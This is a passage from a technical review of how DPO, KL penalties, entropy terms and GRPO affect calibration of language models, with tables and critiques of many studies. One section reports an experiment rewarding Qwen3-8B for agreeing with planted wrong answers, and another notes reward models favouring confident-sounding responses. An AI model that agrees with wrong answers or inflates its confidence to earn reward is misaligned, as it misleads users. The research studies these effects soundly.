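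Whether the numbers themselves apply depends on how the researchers turned response probabilities into confidence. They used "the exponentials of normalized scores" for the two responses, but did not define the normalisation in their description of the experiment. The table shows how much the choice of normalisation matters for an invented pair of 100-token responses. As before, 70% of people prefer the first response, but here the reference model gives it a log-probability 20 nats higher than the second.

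| Score for each response | Confidence before DPO | Optimum, β = 0.9 | Optimum, β = 0.3 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Average log-probability per token | 55% | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| Total log-probability minus the reference model's | 50% | 72% | 94% | 99.98% |

With total log-probabilities, the model is about 30 points overconfident from the start, and DPO doesn't change that. With per-token averages, it is underconfident throughout, though slightly less so at smaller betas. Only the last method reproduces both trends for this pair, because its confidence starts at 50% and rises furthest at the smallest beta. Other pairs could behave differently, so this is only weak evidence of what the researchers did.

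If they averaged per token, the rise in ECE might even reflect growing underconfidence. In a related experiment on the same data, their reverse KL model picked the preferred response 67% of the time. A model with that accuracy and a confidence near 55% would be underconfident by about 12 points.

### Six penalties with the same beta

The other penalties were forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and three alpha-divergences, which lie between reverse and forward KL. To use them, Wang and colleagues replaced the log-ratio in the DPO loss with a function f′ of the ratio u = π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). At the optimum,

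$$f'(u_1)-f'(u_2)=\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

where u₁ and u₂ are the ratios for the two responses. For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, which gives the familiar DPO result. It is −1/u for forward KL, log(2u/(1 + u)) for Jensen–Shannon and (1 − u^(−α))/α for an alpha-divergence.

Solving this equation for a 70% majority, with two equally likely responses and no others, gives the following confidences.

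| Penalty | β = 0.9 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 72% | 94% | 99.98% |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 71% | 89% | 98% |
| Forward KL | 70% | 85% | 94% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 84% | 98% | 99.99% |

For every penalty in the table, a smaller beta produces more sharpening, but the same beta restrains the model more under some penalties than others. At a beta of 0.3, forward KL allows a confidence of 85% and Jensen–Shannon allows 98%, so a difference in ECE between two penalties could come from the strength of the restraint as well as its form.

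Accuracy on HH also differed, with the reverse KL model predicting 67.2% of preferences correctly and the forward KL model 54.3%. Response entropy was 12.25 for reverse KL and 13.01 for forward KL, so forward KL preserved more diversity, as the derivation suggests. But it learned less about preferences, so its accuracy supports less confidence in its predictions.

The researchers did not plot ECE against measured drift. In Kruzhilov's sweep, drift fell as beta rose from 0.003 to 0.3, so the larger betas here probably kept the model closer to its reference. But beta may have affected calibration in some way other than through drift. The experiment also covers only one small model from 2023 and one dataset, in which human choices are noisy.

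### Qwen3 4B before and after DPO

Parikh and colleagues measured calibration on tasks closer to ordinary question answering. They trained Qwen3 4B on five datasets, which they presented as questions with a fixed set of answers. In SNLI and ANLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in CommonsenseQA it answers questions about everyday knowledge. In TLDR and Reward Bench 2, it picks the preferred text from two or four options.

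The researchers first trained the model with three epochs of SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, they typically sampled ten more DeepSeek-R1 responses per question and labeled those with the right answer as preferred over those with a wrong one. At test time, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers used the probability of the answer label as its confidence.

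They computed ECE with 20 equal-width bins on 500 test questions per dataset, or 187 for Reward Bench 2, and averaged over five random seeds. The table gives the results when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. All figures are percentages, and the error rate is the share of wrong answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, DPO | Error rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
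| Reward Bench 2 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 34.6 |
| SNLI | 72.4 | 75.4 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| ANLI | 71.2 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.0 |
| TLDR | 62.2 | 63.9 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.4 | 73.4 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 26.6 |

The average ECE was 25.1% after SFT and 25.0% after DPO. The researchers conclude that DPO worsened calibration on most of the datasets. ECE rose on four of the five, but by no more than 1.6 points. Each of these changes was smaller than the spread between seeds, whether the tables report variances, as captioned, or standard deviations, as described in the main text.

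On some datasets, the model had little room to become more overconfident. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so average overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate. On CommonsenseQA, ECE after DPO was within a point of the error rate, almost what it would be if the model were certain of every answer. On SNLI, ECE was higher than the error rate, so at least one point must have come from underconfidence in some bins. This ceiling does not explain Reward Bench 2, where ECE could have risen by about 15 points after SFT but fell.

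The reasoning may be why confidence was already so high. Once a model has written several sentences in favour of option B, the letter B is easy to predict. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that calibration can differ considerably before and after the reasoning. Its RL-trained model was poorly calibrated before reasoning, but that model's confidence afterwards was the most useful for picking out reliable answers. DPO could therefore have a larger effect on models that answer immediately with a letter.

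Much of the error may also predate Parikh and colleagues' SFT, but they do not report ECE for Qwen3 4B before that stage. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured an ECE of 0.04 on MMLU for the pretrained Qwen3 4B and 0.24 for the developer's post-trained version. They counted the probability of every option, so their values are not directly comparable with those in the table.

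The researchers' selection procedure probably made DPO look less harmful to calibration than it would in a run tuned for performance. They tried learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ and chose the one with the lower ECE on validation questions, which they also used to choose the checkpoint. They chose the higher rate in 20 of the 25 DPO runs. If a higher rate always harmed calibration more, they should have chosen the lower rate more often.

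Their listed hyperparameters do not include beta, which makes this experiment hard to compare with the one on Pythia. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps during preference training but reported ECE only for the selected one, so the results do not show how calibration changed during training.

### Training on one dataset and testing on others

DPO had a larger effect when the researchers trained the model on MMLU and tested it on the same five datasets. Average ECE rose from 25.8% to 27.9%. More than nine-tenths of the final error was therefore present before DPO.

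| Dataset | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 25 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| SNLI | 33 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| ANLI | 33 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 17.4 | 23.3 |
| TLDR | 50 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 23.1 |

Calibration worsened most clearly on ANLI. If all of its ECE was overconfidence, average confidence rose from 48% to 60%, about twice the rise in accuracy. Under the same assumption, confidence rose more than accuracy on every dataset except SNLI. This pattern is expected if DPO causes overconfidence, and here the model had room to become more confident.

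The results are noisy, however. The reported spread in ANLI's ECE was 13.1 for SFT and 11.1 for DPO. If these figures are standard deviations, they are about twice the 5.9-point rise, but if they are variances, the standard deviations are only 3.6 and 3.3 points.

Accuracy on two datasets was also far below chance. On TLDR, which has only two options in random order, the SFT model was right 25% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so something other than lack of knowledge must have lowered the score, perhaps the format of the answers. ECE on those datasets may partly measure that problem.

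### Adding a calibration loss to DPO

The main purpose of *CATTO* was to test an extra loss that keeps confidence in line with correctness during DPO. For a response of T tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cal}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\tilde z_t(1-c_t)+(1-\tilde z_t)c_t\bigr],\qquad \tilde z_t=\sigma(p_t-q_t)$$

Here c_t is the probability of the model's most likely token at position t, p_t is the probability of the token in the training response, and q_t is the highest probability of any other token. The quantity z̃_t stands in for the probability that the model's prediction is correct. It is above one half when the model's top token matches the training response and below one half otherwise. The researchers calculated this loss for both the preferred and the rejected response, multiplied the sum by 0.1 and added the result to the DPO loss.

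They are mistaken that the loss is lowest when confidence equals the probability of being correct. If a model is right on 70% of a set of questions and z̃ is set to 0.7, the loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 at 70% confidence but 0.30 at 100% confidence. For a fixed z̃ the loss is linear in c, so it is lowest at full confidence when z̃ is above one half and at the lowest possible confidence when z̃ is below. In effect, training raises confidence on tokens the model predicts correctly and lowers it on the others.

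Even so, the extra loss lowered ECE compared with DPO alone, by 2.2 to 7.6 points when the training and test questions came from the same dataset and by 1.5 to 10.4 points when they did not. In the same-dataset setting, accuracy changed by −1.3 to +3.2 points. Teaching a model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones can reduce ECE because lower confidence on wrong answers reduces overconfidence. But ECE in the same-dataset setting was still between 15% and 26%, so the model was far from calibrated.

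Training length complicates the comparison, because the runs with the extra loss used 500 preference pairs and two epochs, while ordinary DPO ran for six epochs. The researchers found that their method worked best with limited training, but they did not report an equally short run of ordinary DPO. If ECE rises steadily during DPO, stopping early would explain some of the benefit.

Shorter training probably would not account for all of the reduction in ECE. A shorter DPO run should end nearer to the SFT model, yet with the extra loss ECE was below the SFT value on all five datasets in both settings. Early stopping alone could produce this only if calibration first improved during DPO, as it did on MMLU in some of the instruction-tuning runs by Zhu and colleagues. An equally short run of ordinary DPO would show how much of the reduction comes from stopping early.

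### Where DPO changed more, or helped

DPO hurt calibration more than SFT did in another family of models. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the pretrained Mistral 7B with one version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT and then DPO. They asked open-ended questions, sampled 50 responses to each, grouped the responses by meaning, and measured confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

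Diversity changed differently in a closely related set of Mistral models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 200 questions and counted how many distinct groups they formed. The average was 9.28 for the pretrained model, 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after one epoch of DPO with a beta of 0.1. The two stages reduced diversity by about the same amount, so this proxy would not have shown DPO to be the more harmful stage for calibration.

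Results from proxies also differ on which stage changes a model most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Storytelling has no right answers, so these figures don't show whether either model became overconfident.

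DPO can reduce ECE. In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-4B-Instruct across seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.117, although SFT on the same data lowered it to 0.034. The paper attributes the improvement under DPO to higher accuracy. On the four tasks with labelled answers, accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 points and ECE fell by 4.5 points, which fits this explanation and suggests that confidence rose slightly.

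Across all seven tasks, confidence also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.806 to 0.785. A developer who looked only at ECE would have missed this drop.

### Checkpoints that could fill the gap

Researchers could now run a much better version of the Pythia experiment. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public models from before and after the DPO stage of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Researchers can use these to compare calibration before and after DPO, but not to see how it changed during DPO. Developers have also released some checkpoints from within post-training. The OLMo 2 checkpoints named in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) include steps from the final Instruct releases and from reinforcement learning, both of which come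 after DPO.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2 1B and saved a DPO checkpoint every 500 updates, or every 64,000 preference pairs. Measuring ECE and drift at checkpoints like these, and repeating the run at several betas, would show whether models with equal drift are equally well calibrated.

Calibration research has often started from finished models rather than training checkpoints. Xiao and colleagues tested ways of repairing overconfidence on the final DPO version of OLMo 2 7B, as did *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers generally do not measure calibration during training and so do not optimise for it.

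Measuring only at the start and end of training could hide large changes in between. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models with SFT for ten epochs and used the prediction rejection ratio to measure, after each epoch, how well several confidence scores separated good outputs from bad. A score's ratio could fall by up to 0.290 from one epoch to the next. Which score performed best also changed during training.

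The prompt should stay the same at every checkpoint. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six post-trained models on MMLU with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Adding the template alone raised average ECE by 2.7 points, more than the average rise from DPO in either setting tested in *CATTO*.

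## KL penalties and calibration in reinforcement learning

A KL penalty can limit the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration. In the clearest comparison, ECE roughly doubled without a penalty and rose only slightly with one. However, that experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, not responses that people preferred. Most of the evidence likewise comes from training that rewarded checkable answers or a synthetic target, and researchers often measured confidence by agreement among samples or by the probability of a whole response.

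### Setting the KL budget

The simplest way to limit drift is to choose a KL coefficient before training and keep it fixed. Developers usually tune it for response quality. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, human ratings were best at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. That sweep did not measure calibration, which may be best at a different value.

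A fixed coefficient does not fix the drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift. For some experiments they therefore chose a target drift and used a controller to adjust the coefficient:

$$\beta_{t+1}=(1+0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t,\qquad e_t=\min\!\left(0.2,\;\max\!\left(-0.2,\;\frac{D_t}{D^*}-1\right)\right)$$

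Here D_t is the measured drift at update t, D* is the target, and e_t is the relative error between them, limited to 20% in either direction. One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats. With that target, a measured drift of 10 nats gives a relative error of 0.25, which the controller cuts to 0.2. A coefficient of 0.1 then becomes 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. Since no update can raise the coefficient by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

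The controller makes runs easier to compare, but it controls only total drift, and a drift of 8 nats is enough to make almost any single answer certain.

KL controllers can also interfere with training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without one. With the controller, the reward began to fall midway through the run because the model had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without the controller, PPO reached a high reward but drifted much further.

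Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of the same post-training course that many developers now use a KL penalty with a small fixed coefficient or no penalty. The recipes for two recent models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it.

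Drift does not necessarily grow without limit without a penalty. Lambert shows one unpenalised run in which drift rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes. PPO also restrains how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself, and Gao and colleagues note that this makes drift from the starting model grow much more slowly.

### How the estimator changes the penalty

A KL coefficient can have different effects in two training programs even if everything else is the same. Computing the exact drift would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators, K1 and K3. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's, then

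$$K1=-\log r,\qquad K3=r-1-\log r$$

The table applies both to the earlier example in which training raises option B from 60% to 90%.

| Sampled answer | Trained model's probability | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Any other option | 0.1 | −1.386 | 1.614 |
| Weighted average | | 0.226 | 0.226 |

Both estimators give the correct drift on average, but their effect on training depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

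- **K1 in the reward** gives the correct gradient on average.
- **K1 in the loss** has no effect on average, whatever the coefficient. In the example, a small increase δ in B's probability raises K1 by δ/0.9 when the model samples B and lowers it by δ/0.1 when it samples another option. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, the two changes cancel.
- **K3 in the loss**, the version that the GRPO algorithm made popular, acts like a forward KL penalty on each token. For the 70% majority discussed earlier, a coefficient of 0.3 gives an optimal confidence of 85% with forward KL and 94% with reverse KL. For one-token answers, this placement should therefore sharpen less at the same coefficient.
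- **K3 in the reward** gives a biased gradient. Training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient Shah and colleagues tried, from 0.05 to 1.

They tested these versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, probably because it adds noise without any average pull toward the reference. K1 in the reward gave the best results. For Qwen at a coefficient of 0.05, its relative gains over K3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. The researchers measured accuracy and stability, not calibration, but a study of calibration still needs to report the estimator and its placement as well as the coefficient.

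### ECE with and without a penalty

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, provide the most direct evidence that a KL penalty affects calibration. They trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model for 700 steps on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their main algorithm was GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. They compared training with no penalty, with a reverse KL penalty, and with a bounded penalty of their own. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.04.

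They measured calibration on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. They sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In the table, a mathematics problem from MATH or GSM8K counts as solved if any of four attempts is right, while TruthfulQA accuracy uses a single answer.

| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
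|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 79.1% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 85.4% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Reverse KL | 51.0% | 81.8% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Bounded penalty | 60.0% | 86.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

The reverse KL penalty prevented most of the increase in ECE but halved the improvement on MATH. The bounded penalty kept nearly all of that improvement with only a slightly higher ECE. Two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, showed the same pattern. Their ECEs were 0.240 and 0.260 without a penalty, and between 0.129 and 0.139 with either penalty.

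The bounded penalty compares the trained model with a mixture that is 80% the trained model and 20% the reference. If training raises a token's probability from 1% to 90%, the ordinary log-ratio is 4.5 nats, but the bounded one is only 0.22 nats and cannot exceed ln(1/0.8), or about 0.223. The model can therefore make a rewarded token much more likely with only a small penalty. Increasing the trained model's share of the mixture from 0% to 40%, 80% and 90% raised ECE slightly each time, from 0.125 to 0.128, 0.132 and 0.138. A weaker penalty would be expected to have this effect, but the differences are small and the results tables don't include the spread between runs.

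Without a KL penalty, ECE may have risen mainly because the model lost factual knowledge. Its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 13.9 points, more than the 10.8-point rise in ECE. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so average confidence was at most about 56% after training. If the original model's calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 59%, and training lowered it slightly. These estimates assume that the most common of ten answers is right about as often as the single answer used to measure accuracy.

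Results for the 7-billion-parameter version support the same conclusion. GRPO without a KL penalty lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy from 56.4% to 41.2%, while ECE rose only from 0.089 to 0.145. With a reverse KL penalty, accuracy was 57.6% and ECE was 0.095. A penalty that preserves knowledge can therefore preserve calibration even if it does not make the model less confident.

Li and colleagues instead emphasise sharpening. They tracked the entropy of the 3-billion-parameter model's token probabilities during GRPO training. Without a penalty, entropy fell steeply to almost zero. With reverse KL, it levelled off much higher, and with the bounded penalty it settled in between. They argue that the collapse in entropy directly explains the high ECE. But they measured entropy during training on mathematics problems, so the curves do not show that the model's answers to TruthfulQA became more concentrated.

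In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained only on right responses or only on wrong ones. Without a penalty, ECE was 0.19 after training on right responses and 0.242 after training on wrong ones. The reverse KL penalty lowered these figures to 0.142 and 0.171. Training only on wrong responses without the penalty gave the highest ECE, but learning from wrong responses made the model less certain, even when its answers were correct, so a rise in ECE need not mean overconfidence.

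These experiments support using a penalty, but they don't show how strong it should be. Li and colleagues tried only one nonzero coefficient and did not report how ECE varied with measured drift.

### The entropy coefficient

Developers can also limit sharpening directly, by adding the model's entropy to the training objective with its own coefficient. This is closely related to a KL penalty, because

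$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi_\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where H is the entropy of the trained model's responses. A KL penalty favours high entropy and also favours responses that are likely under the reference model. An entropy term does only the former, so it can limit sharpening without keeping the model close to its reference.

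Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied the entropy coefficient while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. They compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses were generally more probable. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap. The changes were largest with a coefficient of −0.001, which encourages sharpening, and became smaller at 0, 0.001 and 0.002.

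Jin and colleagues describe this as increasing overconfidence and miscalibration, but they did not report ECE for these runs. The ordering also partly results from how confidence was measured. The average negative log-probability per token of a model's own responses is essentially an estimate of its entropy, so a coefficient that lowers entropy will raise the average log-probability whether or not the model becomes overconfident.

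The narrower gap is more informative because it means probability became a worse guide to which responses were right. However, how well probability separates right from wrong responses is different from calibration, since a model can be calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence.

The same study found that performance can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. In one run, an adaptive coefficient kept entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, continued to improve and eventually passed that of the run without an entropy term. GRPO's upper clipping limit restricts how much an update can increase a token's probability, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.28 also prevented entropy from collapsing. The KL coefficient is therefore one of several settings that affect sharpening.

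### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalisation

The reinforcement learning algorithm can also affect calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events with two possible outcomes, using the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while models trained with PPO or RLOO, another group-based algorithm, were well calibrated. The paper attributes the overconfidence to a step in GRPO that divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

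Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and all the predictions in a group are close to 80%. Raising a prediction by one percentage point adds about 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 to the reward if the event happens and subtracts about 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 if it doesn't. Because the event happens four times as often as not, these effects cancel on average, and training doesn't push the prediction up or down.

But the rewards are also spread four times as widely when the event does not happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates from the two outcomes equally large, so the more common outcome determines the overall direction and the prediction moves toward 100%. This argument applies to outcomes that remain uncertain given the prompt, and does not carry over directly to mathematics problems with one right answer. It still implies that a comparison of KL coefficients should keep the algorithm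 fixed, as Li and colleagues did.

### A null result with a sycophantic reward

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested a reward that might be expected to cause serious overconfidence. Qwen3-8B received 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to 0.5 for language that sounded certain. Training used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 for 750 steps. A comparison model received supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to trivia questions.

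Sahoo measured the probabilities of the four answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions, so this study is more relevant to answer probabilities than most of the others.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

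There was no clear loss of calibration, despite the paper's title. ECE rose by 0.006 relative to the original model and by 0.005 relative to the fine-tuned one, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41). The largest gap in any confidence bin rose from 0.199 to 0.223. Sahoo calls the changes consistent in direction, but they could easily be chance. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a real increase of one or two percentage points.

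The KL penalty may have protected the model, or the training may have had little effect. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so it may have resisted the reward. Sahoo suggests that the penalty may have been too weak to preserve calibration fully, but the study used only one coefficient, so it cannot test this.

### When rising accuracy hides overconfidence

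ECE can improve even if a model does not become more cautious. Suppose a model is 90% confident on every question, both before and after training, and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%. Its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.15. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which often produces large gains in accuracy.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, therefore also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy:

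$$\mathrm{PCE}=\sum_{m:\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)>\mathrm{acc}(B_m)}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl[\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr]$$

PCE can show that overconfidence is growing even when ECE falls because underconfidence has decreased. For example, suppose half of a model's predictions are underconfident by 20 percentage points and the other half are overconfident by 10. Its ECE is 0.15 and its PCE is 0.05. If training removes the underconfidence but raises the overconfidence to 15 points, ECE falls to 0.075 while PCE rises to 0.075.

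Ma and colleagues found such a divergence when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Confidence measure | Training stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Confidence stated in words | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
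| Confidence stated in words | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

With token probabilities, ECE improved while PCE worsened. The PCE values need caution because the printed formula cannot produce them if both measures use the same bins. PCE sums only some of the nonnegative terms in ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE, but after GRPO, PCE was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. The researchers may have used different bins or divided by the number of overconfident predictions instead of all predictions.

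PCE does not fully solve the original problem either. In the example where confidence stays at 90%, PCE falls from 0.30 to 0.15 along with ECE. In the results for stated confidence, both measures also fell by 0.063 as accuracy rose by 11 points. Researchers therefore still need to report average confidence and accuracy to show which of them changed.

### Rewards from human preferences

Results from checkable rewards may not carry over to preference training, because the two rewards can favour different answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, a right answer earns one more point than a wrong one, and the KL coefficient is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of the right answer are about 22,000 times higher, which raises its probability to 99.96%. The model becomes almost certain, but it is also almost always right. With a preference reward, the same increase would go to whichever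 answer people preferred, even if it was wrong.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, measured ECE before and after PPO with a reward model fitted to preferences. They asked models to state their confidence in words, so they did not directly measure the calibration of answer probabilities. They conclude that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but Llama3-8B's ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons across six datasets and two ways of prompting, and its accuracy rose in all nine.

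The largest change was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model reasoned before answering. ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the error was all overconfidence, average confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%, and ECE fell because the model got more answers right.

Leng and colleagues also found a reason why preference rewards could make models overstate their confidence. When they attached high and low confidence scores to identical responses, reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high confidence scores, even for responses that people had rejected. A KL penalty would limit how far a model could exploit this bias, but their main comparisons did not vary the KL coefficient.

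No published PPO experiment on preference rewards seems to have both varied the KL coefficient and reported ECE. Zhu and colleagues found that PPO caused no significant further harm to calibration, but did not list their coefficient. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient on two preference datasets and measured reward and drift at the end of each run. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that a larger penalty partly prevented the loss of earlier skills. A larger penalty could therefore help calibration if forgetting lowers accuracy, as it may have in Li and colleagues' experiments.

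A sweep that measured ECE as well as drift could also show whether the KL coefficient affects calibration other than through drift. In one set of reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that the true quality of responses depended only on drift, whatever the coefficient. The penalty therefore had much the same effect on quality as stopping early, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings. If calibration behaved the same way, a developer could protect it equally well with a stronger penalty or a shorter run.

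## Whether calibration is lost gradually or abruptly

No published experiment clearly shows calibration collapsing at a threshold during preference training, but few have measured it often enough to rule this out. A collapse could take two forms, which need different evidence. Calibration could collapse within a few updates of a single run, or it could change smoothly within every run but end up very different in two runs with almost the same beta.

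### Fast changes early in a run

When Wang and colleagues trained Pythia with DPO, ECE rose over the run, but their smoothed curves would have blurred any jump. Reinforcement learning can change a model much faster. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept only a small fraction of its original entropy per token after the first 20 steps of GRPO training on mathematics problems.

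Entropy can fall quickly without there being a threshold. If each training step removes 12% of the remaining entropy, 8% is left after 20 steps and less than 1% after 40. A researcher who saved a checkpoint every 100 steps would see nearly all the entropy disappear between the first two checkpoints, even though every step removed the same proportion. With a threshold, entropy might barely change for 50 steps and then mostly disappear within five.

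Xu and colleagues plotted only the first 20 steps, so their curves do not show where entropy levelled off. In the longer GRPO runs by Li and colleagues, entropy fell and then levelled off. DPO's preference margin also tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. These curves look more like rapid early change followed by a plateau than a sudden change at a threshold.

Xu and colleagues also compared the probability of wrong responses under the trained and reference models. As training progressed, a substantial share of these responses became much more probable. This suggests that confident errors accumulate over a run and do not all appear during the early fall in entropy. However, the log-ratio of trained to reference probability, averaged over all of the trained model's own responses, is the KL divergence, so some of the increase would come from drift alone. Xu and colleagues did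 not report ECE.

In some runs, drift speeds up later in training. In Kruzhilov's HH-RLHF run with a beta of 0.005, drift rose far more in the last two epochs than in the three before them. Kruzhilov also found that gradients at the smaller betas surged late in training on this dataset. As a model changes, its preference margin can become more sensitive to its parameters, which makes later updates larger, so drift can accelerate without crossing any threshold.

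### Five checkpoints in eight DPO runs

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on when damage occurs during DPO, although the evidence concerns accuracy rather than calibration. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B for 180 updates with eight random seeds. The loss used average log-probabilities per token and included a supervised term that kept the preferred responses likely. One test task was to sort questions about financial filings into five categories by writing the correct label.

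The table gives averages over the eight seeds. Yuan reports margins multiplied by beta, which is 0.5, so the table shows them divided by 0.5 to match the definition used here.

| Updates | Preference margin per token | Accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 93.8% | not reported | not reported |
| 20 | 1.5 nats | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 24 to 30 | 2.2 nats | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
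| 84 to 98 | 6.2 nats | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 112 to 138 | 10.3 nats | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 180 | 13.5 nats | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

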